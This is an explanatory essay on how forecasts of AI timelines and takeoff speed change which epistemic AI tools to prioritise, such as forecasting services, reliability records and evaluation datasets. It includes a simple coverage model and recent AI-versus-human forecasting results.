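# How AI timelines and takeoff speed change which epistemic AI tools to build first

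## Epistemic AI tools and the forecasts behind them

Epistemic AI applications are tools and services that use AI to help people reach true beliefs or better judgements. Examples include a system that estimates how likely a war is and a browser add-on that traces a quoted statistic to its origin. Work on such tools is often called "AI for epistemics". Much of the interest comes from people who worry about advanced AI. They expect governments, companies and voters to face a series of unfamiliar decisions about AI, and want them to anticipate those decisions.

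Forethought, a research nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI, has published much of the work on this subject. Its paper *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) covers epistemic applications, tools for coordination (such as automated negotiation), and tools aimed at one particular danger (such as screening for pandemic pathogens). The paper's central claim is that people can speed up the arrival of a chosen application instead of waiting for the market to supply it. The gain may be only weeks or months for the most obviously profitable applications, but it could be many months or even years for those that companies neglect or find hard to picture. These are guesses, since nobody has measured the gains. If they are roughly right, people who want to speed up these tools have to choose which to work on. They choose differently, partly because they have different forecasts of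 when AI will transform the world and how fast events will move once it starts to.

### Four families of tool

Strategic awareness tools help people, mainly inside organisations, understand what is happening around them and what may follow from it. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) describes one called "ambient superforecasting". A user types in a question, as they would into a search engine, and gets back a probability as good as one from a superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record at predicting world events. Strategic awareness tools also include scenario planning and automated analysis of public information.

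Collective epistemics tools help the public judge claims and sources. One example is "community notes for everything", in which potentially misleading content, wherever it appears, comes with context that a large proportion of readers find helpful. Other tools track how reliable a speaker has been on a topic, or show where a piece of data came from.

AI for philosophy and conceptual research covers questions that can't be settled with data. An AI system might help a person reflect on their moral views, or it might itself work on a hard problem in ethics. In the 2025 paper, Forethought gives two reasons to want this: humanity could make subtle but catastrophic moral errors, and a superintelligent AI with poor philosophical foundations could go badly wrong.

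Shared datasets and evaluations are groundwork for other tools and have no end users of their own. Someone who wants AI that stops people making large mistakes could, for instance, collect a dataset of already identified mistakes for developers to train on. Evaluations give developers a target, and a system can sometimes improve its score without human involvement, as AlphaGo did by playing Go against itself. The hope is that, with both in place, a capability becomes available as soon as the underlying models can support it.

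These families of tools overlap. Forethought's collective epistemics category includes tests that compare AI systems for bias, sycophancy and manipulation, which are plainly evaluations as well. The families still differ in ways that matter for timing. A forecasting service can be useful to one ministry even if nobody else uses it, but a public record of who has been reliable does little until many people consult it.

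### Timelines, takeoff and the critical period

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will cross some named threshold. It is best given as a probability distribution, because a single year hides how unsure the forecaster is. The threshold that matters most here is transformative AI, which is AI capable enough to change civilisation. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord suggests three markers for it: AI could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, it has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or it has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He chooses this threshold because plans that mature before it can work as intended, while those that mature later will probably face severe disruption. He accepts that the threshold is vague, and that people might struggle to name the year even after the world has crossed it.

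Takeoff is the period of accelerating progress that begins once AI does most AI research. A fast takeoff lasts months and a slow one lasts years.

The critical period is the time around takeoff when people make the most consequential decisions about AI and can still change them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes the "Point of No Return", after which human decisions can no longer alter the course of events, from the later moment when AI is visibly in charge. He expects the ability to change course to fade gradually, so the critical period might end without anyone noticing when.

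Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, has separate questions on when takeoff will start and how long it will last. In mid-2026 its users expected the first "weakly general" AI in September 2027. They estimated that the first superintelligent AI would follow 28 months after such a system, with a range from about 8 to 117 months. Even if the starting date were certain, the transition could therefore take less than a year or nearly a decade.

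Forecasters can also revise their estimates of timelines and takeoff speed independently. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, reported slightly shorter timelines. In the same update it corrected its model to include the training time needed before software improvements take effect, which made the modelled takeoff somewhat slower. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that evidence that AI is automating AI research is not evidence that superintelligence will follow soon after. Many people with long timelines expect a bottleneck between the two, because AI would have to gather data from domains outside AI research. Someone with that view can accept a very early date for automated research and still expect a slow takeoff.

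### Why early arrival and fast takeoff tend to go together

Even so, many analysts expect short timelines to come with fast takeoff and long timelines with slow takeoff. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, gives two reasons for this view.

AI can speed up its own progress through three feedback loops: improving software, designing better chips, and helping to expand chip production. The software loop is much faster than the other two because new software runs on existing chips, while a new chip design has to be manufactured and expanding production requires more factories. AI is also likely to take over the faster loops first. So if AI research is fully automated by 2027, software will probably drive most of the progress that follows, and capabilities will climb quickly. An explosion of progress that comes only in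 the 2040s is more likely to depend on expanding chip production, presumably because software alone wasn't enough, and its speed would be limited by how fast factories can be built.

The other reason is a common cause. If each step up in capability proves difficult, expensive or slow, AI takes longer both to reach any given threshold and to climb beyond it.

If short timelines come with a fast takeoff, tool-builders will have less time both before takeoff and during it. In the note's scenarios, if automated AI research arrives by the end of 2027, governments and most industries outside software will have adopted little AI by then, and there will be no binding international agreement on transformative AI. If it arrives in 2035, the world will have had roughly a decade to get used to AI at today's level or above, including AI tools that improve public reasoning and AI propaganda that degrades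 it. If it arrives in 2045, AI will have been part of the economy for a long time, and people might have human-level AI workers to call on during takeoff.

This tendency doesn't always hold, because the common-cause argument works only if technical difficulty is what delays AI. If governments or companies deliberately hold development back, AI arrives later but the steps are no harder, so takeoff could still be fast once they stop holding it back.

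### What forecasters currently expect

In early 2026, Ord's median for transformative AI was 2038, and his 80% interval ran from 3 to 100 years. He thinks everyone should hold a similarly broad view because experts persistently disagree. He compares his forecast with that of Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and is a leading figure among those with short timelines. Kokotajlo's median at that point was 2030, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. As an example of longer timelines, Ord cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose personal median for the full automation of remote work was 2045.

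Forecasts from larger groups vary just as widely. Metaculus users put the first "general" AI in November 2030. LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts and superforecasters, gave a median of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI) in April and May 2026. That figure comes from Lee (2026), *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean comparison of AGI forecasts. The institute's own account, *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, reports that panelists had by then raised their expectations of AI's impact compared with the summer of 2025.

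All of these figures predate a report published in early November 2026 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's uncertainty range as about 1.3 to 3 times. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, AI building better AI.) METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

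The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's estimate to mean that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times faster. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's model-based distribution, their most aggressive, had given under 4% to an acceleration that large by November. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers without any AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously put the chance of this before 2029 at 50%. Earlier that year, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved his median for automated coding, a lesser milestone, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

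| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Threshold | Forecast | Includes METR's November report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, cited by Ord | By early 2026 | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 | No |
| Ord | Early 2026 | AI that could take over if misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years | No |
| Kokotajlo, cited by Ord | Early 2026 | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030; 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 | No |
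| LEAP panel, reported by Lee | April–May 2026 | AI that beats the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost | Median 2050 | No |
| Metaculus | Mid-2026 | First "general" AI system | November 2030; range from March 2028 to October 2036 | No |
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Yes |
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 | Yes |
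| Mowshowitz | 18 November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | Yes |

Some of the spread comes from differing definitions. The same Metaculus crowd places "weakly general" and "general" AI more than three years apart, and Ord's threshold includes an effect on the world that would take time to appear after the capability did. Lee notes that one prominent forecast, the *State of AI Report*'s "AGI 2027", has no definition, so it is unclear how anyone could score it. The forecasts also assume different conditions. The AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, so its dates should be earlier than those in a forecast that allows for a pause.

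Different definitions don't explain the whole gap between the forecasts, though. The LEAP panel's median is twenty years later than Kokotajlo's, even though its bar seems, if anything, to require less capability, so the two also disagree about how AI will develop. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives some reason to discount the later date. It reports that nearly everyone underestimated AI progress over the preceding 18 months, and that superforecasters were among the furthest off. This is only limited evidence, because a forecaster can underestimate progress over the next year and a half and still be right that a serious obstacle lies further on.

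The November figures have critics too. In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported that AI made their own work as much as 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, but some commentators, including Tadepalli, had used them to show how AI assistance alone could account for the acceleration. Tadepalli has since changed his mind. He calculates that if the true speed-up were even 7 times, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its frontier models, and he doubts that its researchers would agree. Answers to a survey at OpenAI imply a speed-up closer to 1.3 times. He suspects that extra computing power for experiments explains about as much of the acceleration as AI assistance does. If so, the feedback from AI to AI research is weaker than the 2027 forecasts assume.

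Other well-known forecasters have nonetheless moved in the same direction as Lifland's group. Ord had reported that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's median forecast was 2032 for AI that learns on the job as readily as a human in any white-collar role. According to Mowshowitz, Patel now expects superintelligence, a more demanding milestone, by 2030.

### What the dates mean for a tool

An epistemic tool can improve important decisions only if it arrives before people make them, but one that a team builds in haste may soon be obsolete.

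A team that starts building a public record of commentators' reliability in December 2026 might need two years to build it and another year before many people consult it. The record would then be widely used from the end of 2029. By Ord's median, that leaves more than eight years before transformative AI. But if Lifland and colleagues are right, AI will by then have been running AI research for at least two years, and after a fast takeoff the decisions the record could have informed may already have been made. The team could instead build custom software around a present-day model and release it in three months, but the next general-purpose model may do the same job unaided, so the team's work would give users only a few months' head start. Forethought thinks even a short-lived boost like this can be worth the effort if it falls in the critical period, so the team needs some view of when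 that period will be.

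## How a forecast changes the value of a tool

Whether a tool helps with the decisions that matter most depends on how much its time in use overlaps with the critical period. Its time in use begins after the adoption lag, the delay before the intended users of a working tool use it regularly. It ends with the tool's useful life, when the tool is no longer better than what would have existed without the team's effort.

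A simple model connects the two. Call the share of the critical period during which a tool is in use its coverage, so that a tool in use for one year of a two-year critical period has a coverage of 0.5. Nobody knows when the critical period will come, so a builder has to consider several scenarios and add up the results:

expected value = sum over scenarios of (probability × leverage × coverage)

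Leverage is how much a working tool would matter if a particular timeline turned out to be true. Forethought uses the word more broadly, for a strategy's whole expected impact in a scenario, which would include whether the work is ready in time. Here coverage already accounts for readiness, so leverage excludes it. Leverage can start at 1 in every scenario.

The scenarios are about the critical period rather than the date when AI reaches some capability, because the two can be years apart. A post on the blog Multiplier gives rough figures from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who estimates a 25% chance that AI fully automates AI research by September 2028 and a 50% chance by March 2031. Yet he places only 15% of the importance of decisions about AI before 2029, and 40% after 2036.

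### Three projects, three critical periods

Suppose a team starting now can take on one of three projects. All the dates and probabilities in this example are illustrative.

Project A is a forecasting service for officials, built around today's models and used from year 0.5 to year 2. Starting at year 0.5 is optimistic. In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Lukas Finnveden worries about friction in working with governments and tentatively suggests improving such services elsewhere first. Ending at year 2 is easier to defend. He expects a lot of work that improves AI's epistemic abilities in the short run to stop mattering after a couple of years, because either more computing power solves the same problem or someone with more resources does it better.

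Project B is a public record of how reliable commentators have been. It is in use from year 4 to year 19, because the team needs the first four years to build it, grade enough claims and win an audience. The 15 years of use are based on the assumption that later competitors will struggle to displace a record with years of history and an established readership.

Project C is a collection of reusable data and evaluations that developers use to train or test AI systems from year 1.5 to year 7.5. The example generously assumes that decision-makers benefit as soon as developers start using it. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) gives a reason to expect the collection to outlast the forecasting service: high-quality datasets depend less on the details of current AI systems than software written around one particular model does.

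The critical period might start in year 1 and last one year, start in year 5 and last two, or start in year 15 and last four. The later periods are longer because late arrival tends to go with slow takeoff.

| Project | Time in use | Coverage of years 1–2 | Coverage of years 5–7 | Coverage of years 15–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: forecasting service | Year 0.5 to 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B: reliability record | Year 4 to 19 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
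| C: data and evaluations | Year 1.5 to 7.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Someone who expects AI to automate AI research in 2027 might give the three scenarios probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. The data and evaluations would then be worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.55. Ord's forecast for Forethought gives about a 10% chance of transformative AI within three years, and someone closer to his view might give the scenarios probabilities of 10%, 40% and 50%.

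| Probability of a critical period starting in year 1 / 5 / 15 | A: forecasting service | B: reliability record | C: data and evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% / 20% / 10% | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 10% / 40% / 50% | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 30% / 40% / 30% | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

The forecasting service is more valuable than the reliability record whenever the early scenario is more likely than not. Two people who agree on everything about the tools could therefore rank these two projects in opposite orders if one gives that scenario a 40% chance and the other gives it 60%.

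The data and evaluations never rank first or last in the table, and their value changes the least. They would rank first for someone who gave the scenarios probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, with an expected value of 0.65 against 0.50 for each of the others. They therefore suit a builder who thinks the critical period will probably come within several years but can't say which year.

Long timelines favour slow projects only if those projects keep their lead for a long time. The reliability record's good results depend heavily on its fifteen-year useful life, which is a strong assumption, since Forethought finds it hard to imagine anyone bringing an important application forward by decades. If somebody else would have built an equally good record by year 9, the team's version makes no difference to a critical period that starts in year 15. Its value under the long-timelines forecast then drops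 from 0.90 to 0.40, slightly below the data and evaluations.

### Adding leverage

A builder can also reverse the ranking without changing the forecast, by deciding that work matters more in some scenarios than in others. The Multiplier post weights work before 2029 three times as heavily as work from 2029 to 2036, and work after 2036 one third as heavily. It adapts these weights from a 2024 survey that asked a slightly different question.

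In its example, someone could spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree that would make them 40% more effective in each year until 2036. If years are weighted only by Greenblatt's estimates of when the important decisions fall, the degree is worth doing, because the student misses a period with 15% of the importance but is 40% more effective during the following period, which has 45%. If years are also weighted by leverage, those before 2029 carry about 44% of the total weight, and the student should skip the degree.

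Applying the same weights of 3, 1 and 1/3 to the 30/40/30 forecast above gives 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. Rescaling these to add up to 100% gives roughly 64%, 29% and 7%. The forecasting service is now worth 0.64, the data and evaluations 0.61 and the reliability record 0.36. Without leverage, the record was worth more than twice as much as the forecasting service.

The post describes the weights as crude and possibly totally wrong. The ranking is sensitive to them, so a builder could be quite sure of the forecast and still have no firm ranking. With weights of 2, 1 and 1/2, the data and evaluations come first at 0.61, followed by the forecasting service at 0.52 and the record at 0.48.

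### Separating takeoff speed from arrival date

In the three scenarios, the earliest critical period is also the shortest, so it isn't clear whether the early start or the short length helps the forecasting service. Keeping the start at year 1 and changing only the length would separate the two effects.

| Length of a critical period starting in year 1 | A: forecasting service | B: reliability record | C: data and evaluations |
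|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 year | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 years | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 4 years | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.88 |

If the critical period lasts three months, only the forecasting service is ready in time. If it lasts longer than 18 months, the data and evaluations are more useful than the service. If it lasts four years, the service is obsolete for most of it and is no more useful than a reliability record that is ready only for the final year. Short timelines therefore favour quick-to-build tools only if takeoff is also fast.

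In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Eli Lifland estimated how long it would take to get from an "automated coder", which could replace an AI company's entire coding staff, to superintelligence. He gave a 30% chance of less than a year and a 60% chance of less than three years. The model alone gave 26% and 43%, which he raised mainly because it left out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

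That interval can serve as a rough stand-in for the critical period. Suppose the critical period is certain to start in year 1, with a 30% chance of lasting six months, a 30% chance of lasting two years and a 40% chance of lasting five. The data and evaluations are then worth about 0.59, the forecasting service 0.53 and the reliability record 0.16. So certainty about a very early start isn't enough to rank the quickest tool first.

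The three scenarios assume that a late arrival brings a slow takeoff, which may be wrong. Kokotajlo, writing for the AI Futures Project, suggests that a late takeoff could be extremely fast, because companies would have accumulated vast amounts of computing power by then and the first methods to cross the threshold may use it inefficiently.

If a faster takeoff shortened the year-15 critical period from four years to three months, the reliability record would still cover all of it and the other two projects would still cover none of it. Takeoff speed changes the ranking mainly when the critical period falls near the beginning or end of a tool's time in use.

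### When a speed-up is worth the effort

*AI Tools for Existential Security*, which Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt wrote for Forethought, makes a similar distinction without the numbers. Its appendices say that speeding up an application can be worthwhile if the speed-up arrives at a crucial time or is reasonably persistent.

The forecasting service relies on the first condition. In a podcast interview, Vaintrob points out that a month's head start matters more when AI is improving quickly. Negotiators in the middle of treaty talks might care a great deal about getting the next big improvement to their negotiation tools now, even if it would arrive in a month anyway.

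Temporary boosts of this kind can be large. Vaintrob recalls research from late 2023 by Epoch, which studies trends in AI, on fine-tuning, better prompting and supporting software. Epoch found that these could fairly easily improve a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in the computing power used to train it. The figures come from much older models, so the gains available now may be quite different.

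The value of the reliability record depends on its lasting. A speed-up can also outlast the tool that produced it, because some gains compound. Better forecasting tools might generate useful data earlier or help automate research on forecasting, which would bring forward the systems that replace them. In that case, the useful life in the coverage model is too short, because the first service stops being useful in year 2 but its successors keep arriving earlier than they otherwise would.

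Both conditions assume that the team can make a difference. Forethought describes several ways it might not. Companies may already have taken the best opportunities. A funded project may merely displace a commercial one, so that the application returns to its previous path as soon as the funding stops. Automation may later make the same work trivially easy to repeat. Or the technology underlying the tool may change, as happened to older translation software when deep learning arrived.

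These are reasons to choose projects carefully, but the work can still be worthwhile. If the market takes a year or two to catch up, a tool is useful in the meantime, and the forecasting service may not need to last any longer than that. Teams can also look for applications that companies neglect. Vaintrob gives government officials as an example of users who won't spend much on technology, so a service for them may face less competition than one for investors.

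A team that depends on good timing has to predict the start of the critical period to within months, while a team with a lasting advantage can be wrong by a decade, provided that the period doesn't start before its tool is ready. The forecasting service covers the whole of a one-year critical period only if the period starts between month 6 and month 12. The reliability record covers the whole period if it starts at any time between year 4 and year 18.

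### Getting protection before danger

A small head start can have a large effect if it changes the order in which capabilities arrive. Forethought argues that even a modest speed-up could put a protective capability ahead of the dangerous one it guards against.

Suppose AI will be able to produce convincing fabricated evidence at scale in 20 months, and tools for tracing such evidence to its source will be ready in 22. Speeding up the tools by three months would give people access to them a month before AI has that ability. Speeding them up by one month would halve the gap but leave people exposed for a month. If the tools would have been a year behind, a three-month speed-up would leave nine months of exposure. The extra benefit of having the tools first comes only when the speed-up is larger than the gap.

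Coverage doesn't capture this jump, because a tool available for half the critical period gets half the value. That is reasonable if important decisions are spread evenly over the period, but it overvalues a tool that arrives just after an irreversible mistake and undervalues one that is available for the single decision that matters.

By default, protective epistemic tools may well arrive after AI tools for building new technologies. In his 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden contrasts AI that helps people understand and predict the world with AI that helps them build new technologies. People building technology usually get clearer feedback about what works and can more easily use precise mathematical models. Forecasting, policy and strategy need messier information from many fields and are more vulnerable to political bias. Finnveden suspects it would be good for understanding to advance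 ahead of technology, because new technologies can cause accidents or fall into the wrong hands, but he isn't confident of this.

A faster takeoff can make the order easier to change. If AI progress became ten times faster, a gap of ten months at today's pace would shrink to one month, and a two-month head start would be enough to close it. This works only if the head start doesn't shrink along with the gap, as it may if it consists of slightly better software.

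A team has a better chance of keeping its lead if it has already done work that AI can't speed up much. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* identifies some work that happens on human time-scales, such as collecting human judgements and setting up ways to record researchers' discussions. Winning an institution's trust is probably similar. A team that does this work two months early may still be two months ahead during a fast takeoff. The tool must also be in use, because a tracing tool can't protect anyone until officials adopt it.

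### What the model leaves out

The coverage model counts only what happens during the critical period. If that period starts in year 15, the public will already have used the reliability record for 11 years, and the model leaves out any better decisions made in that time. Early tools can also make later ones easier to build and adopt. Vaintrob is often interested in small near-term applications because they demonstrate demand and give people practice at building this kind of tool. Part of the forecasting service's value might come from making officials more ready to adopt a better tool in year 3.

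The comparison also assumes that all three projects do equal good while they are in use, which is unlikely. If the reliability record did three times as much good per year as the forecasting service, it would be worth 0.90 under the short-timelines forecast, and the service would be worth 0.70. Nobody has measured these benefits, and a threefold error in estimating them could matter more than a large disagreement about timelines.

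Adoption is also uncertain. If the reliability record had only a 50% chance of ever being used, its value under the 30/40/30 forecast would drop from 0.70 to 0.35, below the 0.55 for the data and evaluations. The forecasting service could lose value through late adoption. If officials didn't start using it until year 1.5 and it still became obsolete in year 2, its value under the short-timelines forecast would halve, from 0.70 to 0.35. If the critical period lasted only three months, the service would miss all of it. Forethought expects adoption and trust to become more important bottlenecks as AI makes tools easier to build, so these risks may matter more than development time.

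The model also keeps each tool's dates the same in every scenario. But rapid AI progress would probably shorten both the time needed to build the forecasting service and the time before a better AI model replaces it, while slow progress would lengthen both. The model also assumes that no tool affects when transformative AI arrives.

Finally, this comparison treats the choice as permanent. A team that needed only six months to build the forecasting service could then start on the reliability record and have it in use from year 4.5, early enough to cover both later critical periods in full. If the team started with the record, the forecasting service would come too late to cover year 1. This favours building the quick tool first, even for someone with fairly long timelines, as long as running the service doesn't take up time the team needs for the record.

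## The case for tools that decision-makers can use now

People who expect a very fast takeoff have a simpler reason to build the quick tool first, which is that they doubt there will be time for a second one. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who runs Elicit, which makes software that helps people interpret scientific research, describes this worry in an October 2025 talk, *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?* He thinks that once human-level AI takes over AI research, people could get vastly more done than before but may have only "6-12 months" until superintelligence. If tools for reasoning haven't made much progress by then, he thinks things could be "pretty tough".

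Stuhlmüller posed the range as a question and gave no model for it. The range is at the fast end of what forecasters expect. Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow an automated coder within a year, though he would presumably give a higher figure if the year were counted from a later milestone.

Stuhlmüller also wants tools for the general public, such as reliability scores next to social media accounts. The argument for concentrating on a few people comes more from Lukas Finnveden's 2024 essay for Forethought. Finnveden expects frontier AI companies and governments to have the best access to new models when transformative AI first arrives, and their decisions are the ones he most wants to be well informed. They might have to decide whether to hand more research to AI, or what terms to accept in a deal with China. A six-month window could easily pass without an election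 or a major new law, so the public would have little chance to intervene.

Finnveden thinks most of the risk of an AI takeover comes from "unforced errors". The vast majority of powerful people don't want AI to take over, but he believes many of them underestimate the danger. If he expected people to have well-calibrated beliefs about the danger, he would more than halve his estimate of the probability of a takeover. This is one person's judgement, but anyone who shares it has good reason to spend scarce time on a small number of users.

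Those users would need the tools before the window opened. Stuhlmüller suggests that getting people to adopt them might be the most important job. A minister who has never consulted a forecasting system is unlikely to start relying on one during a crisis.

### Forecasting on request

Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes how three strategic awareness tools would work. In one of them, ambient superforecasting, a user asks a vague question, such as how good British AI will be in two years. The system turns it into several questions with checkable answers, perhaps including whether a British model will be in the top ten of a named leaderboard, and may ask the user which are closest to what they meant. For each question, a model trained for forecasting looks up how often similar things have happened, searches for recent information and produces a probability. The system then uses the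 results to answer the original question, and explains how the precise questions may differ from what the user meant.

Much of this already exists. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander asked a system made by the start-up FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. The system took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and answered 7%. A system from a rival company, Preseen, answered 8.8%. A human superforecaster said 5–10%, depending on how one interpreted an ambiguity in the question. They could all be wrong, and nobody will know until 2040. But Alexander estimates that a team of human superforecasters would have cost tens of thousands of dollars and taken weeks.

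A very good forecasting tool would need better predictions, calibration and explanations. (A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.) Forethought notes that current models often fail to detect when a question is unlike those they are good at, and that past frequencies help least with some of the most important questions. However, developers can score forecasts once the outcomes are known and use the scores for training.

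### Scenario planning on tap

An official choosing between two policies needs to know what each might lead to, and a single probability won't tell them. In the scenario-planning tool, the user describes a situation and a proposed action. The system asks about missing details, identifies the main actors, and simulates what happens next. Language models make each actor's decisions, as in a role-playing game, and a "game master" model judges the consequences. After hundreds of runs, the system looks for common outcomes and for points where a small change would have altered the result. The user can then ask what would have happened under a different policy.

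Language models can already write plausible narratives, simulate decisions and repeat the exercise cheaply. Elicit was developing a related tool in 2025. In one example, a user asks what would happen if California tried to secede. The tool first prompts the user for the sources and outcomes they care about. It then lists outcomes, such as a court blocking the attempt, with a probability and a timeline for each, and the user can click any entry to see the supporting quotation. Stuhlmüller thinks current technology could produce tools that understand scenarios better than any human, because a machine can weigh the evidence on each of a very long list of factors.

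The main obstacle is that a scenario may be coherent without being informative. Nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030. If the game master consistently underestimates how often governments miscalculate, averaging over hundreds of runs won't remove the error. Developers can test the system on past events, but today's models were trained on data that includes the outcomes. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of research by Metaculus and others, cites an experiment that found a 52% gap in forecasting scores when researchers asked models to answer as if they didn't have the outcome.

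In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) raises a different objection, that scenario planning is valuable partly because it makes experts and decision-makers think together, and an automated report leaves out that step. The objection is weaker if the alternative is no scenario planning at all, which seems likely when decisions are due every week. A ministry could also hold a workshop and use the software during it.

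### Automated analysis of public information

Forethought's third tool automates open-source intelligence (OSINT), the analysis of publicly available information. A user clicks on a reported action or statement and gets about a page on the likely motives behind it and its other implications. The system keeps a database of facts and earlier inferences about people and organisations, works out how the news relates to them, and summarises the main points. For example, if an AI company postponed a model, the user might see the evidence for each possible reason, such as a failed safety test, a chip shortage or government pressure.

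Models are already reasonably good at combining financial disclosures, past statements and similar material, and Forethought thinks even a simple list of possible explanations could be better than news coverage that ignores incentives. Identifying the right explanation is much harder, and public information may not settle it. The most valuable facts are often the best hidden, and people who expect this kind of analysis would have more reason to be careful about what they reveal. Forethought's best guess is that the tool would still do more good than harm, but it isn't confident. During a takeoff, a few companies would hold much of the information a government wanted, so the government might learn more from a right to inspect them than from analyzing public sources.

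Intelligence agencies have met similar limits. Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025), in *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, studied whether AI could give the US and British governments earlier warning of wars and coups. In April 2025 they found no system that could predict such events consistently, though they mention some promising cases, including a company's reportedly accurate predictions of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Wars and coups are rare, so there is little data to learn from, and they often depend on individual leaders whose intentions are hard to deduce even from classified intelligence. Both problems would be at least as bad for predicting decisions by the heads of a few AI companies.

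### Why show unfinished tools to powerful people?

Finnveden thinks tools like these are worth demonstrating to AI companies and governments as soon as they start working well, or even before. A convincing demonstration could persuade an AI company to put continuous effort into forecasting and strategic analysis, when it might otherwise use its models almost entirely for technical research. It could also alert governments that AI companies are about to understand events better than anyone else, and prompt them to demand more transparency. The sooner a system starts making forecasts, the longer its track record will be when someone has to decide whether to trust it.

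A demonstration can serve its purpose by showing the right people what is coming, even if a better model soon replaces the tool or a large company drives its makers out of business. This makes the strategy attractive to someone with short timelines, who can't count on any product surviving for long.

Finnveden also argues that political timing matters, because people may be more willing to invest in a new method of finding the truth while they still expect it to support what they already believe. Once they learn that it contradicts them, they may oppose it. A government is in a better position if it commits to publishing AI forecasts of its policies before it has seen any than if it decides after an embarrassing one.

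He is only "somewhat" in favour of demonstrations, though, because powerful people might ignore a forecasting benchmark and judge AI by how clever the latest chatbot seems or how fast AI is changing the world. In August 2024, he also worried that the technology wasn't good enough to be really helpful. There is now much less reason for that worry, at least for ordinary forecasting questions.

### How well AI forecasts now

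The strongest evidence comes from FutureEval, a series of tournaments in which Metaculus compares AI forecasting bots with professional forecasters on questions whose answers nobody yet knows. In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions that resolved within months. The questions included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March. Ten professionals answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots couldn't see their forecasts. Metaculus used the other questions to pick the ten best bots, so that luck on those 99 couldn't get a bot onto the team. It then combined the forecasts within each team and compared the two sets of results.

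The professionals won by 1.25 points per question, down from 20 in the previous comparison a year earlier. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that their lead then shrank to 0.26 points on questions from May to August. The p-value was 0.935, so two equally good teams would nearly always differ by at least this much by chance.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals (0 = equal) | Statistically significant win for the professionals? |
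|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The professionals still did better on 64% of the questions in spring, but when the bots won, they tended to win by larger margins. In Wilson's individual ranking for the summer, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten. It also matters a great deal which bots an organisation uses, as a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

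Bots have done even better in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions open to both people and machines. Humans came first and second in spring 2026, and in July Metaculus users gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning the summer edition. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that by 20 August a bot led and bots held five of the top ten places. When the contest finished in September, AI systems came first and second, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). No AI had won before. But one Cup is a small sample. Partway through the summer, Alexander found that only two of the humans in the spring top ten were in the top ten again.

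The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July 2026 using a different test. Half of ForecastBench's questions are generated automatically from data such as share prices, and the other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Harford reports that by October the best AI systems scored 68.8 and superforecasters 68.9. A perfect forecaster would score 100 and someone who always said 50% would score 50, so both are still far from perfect.

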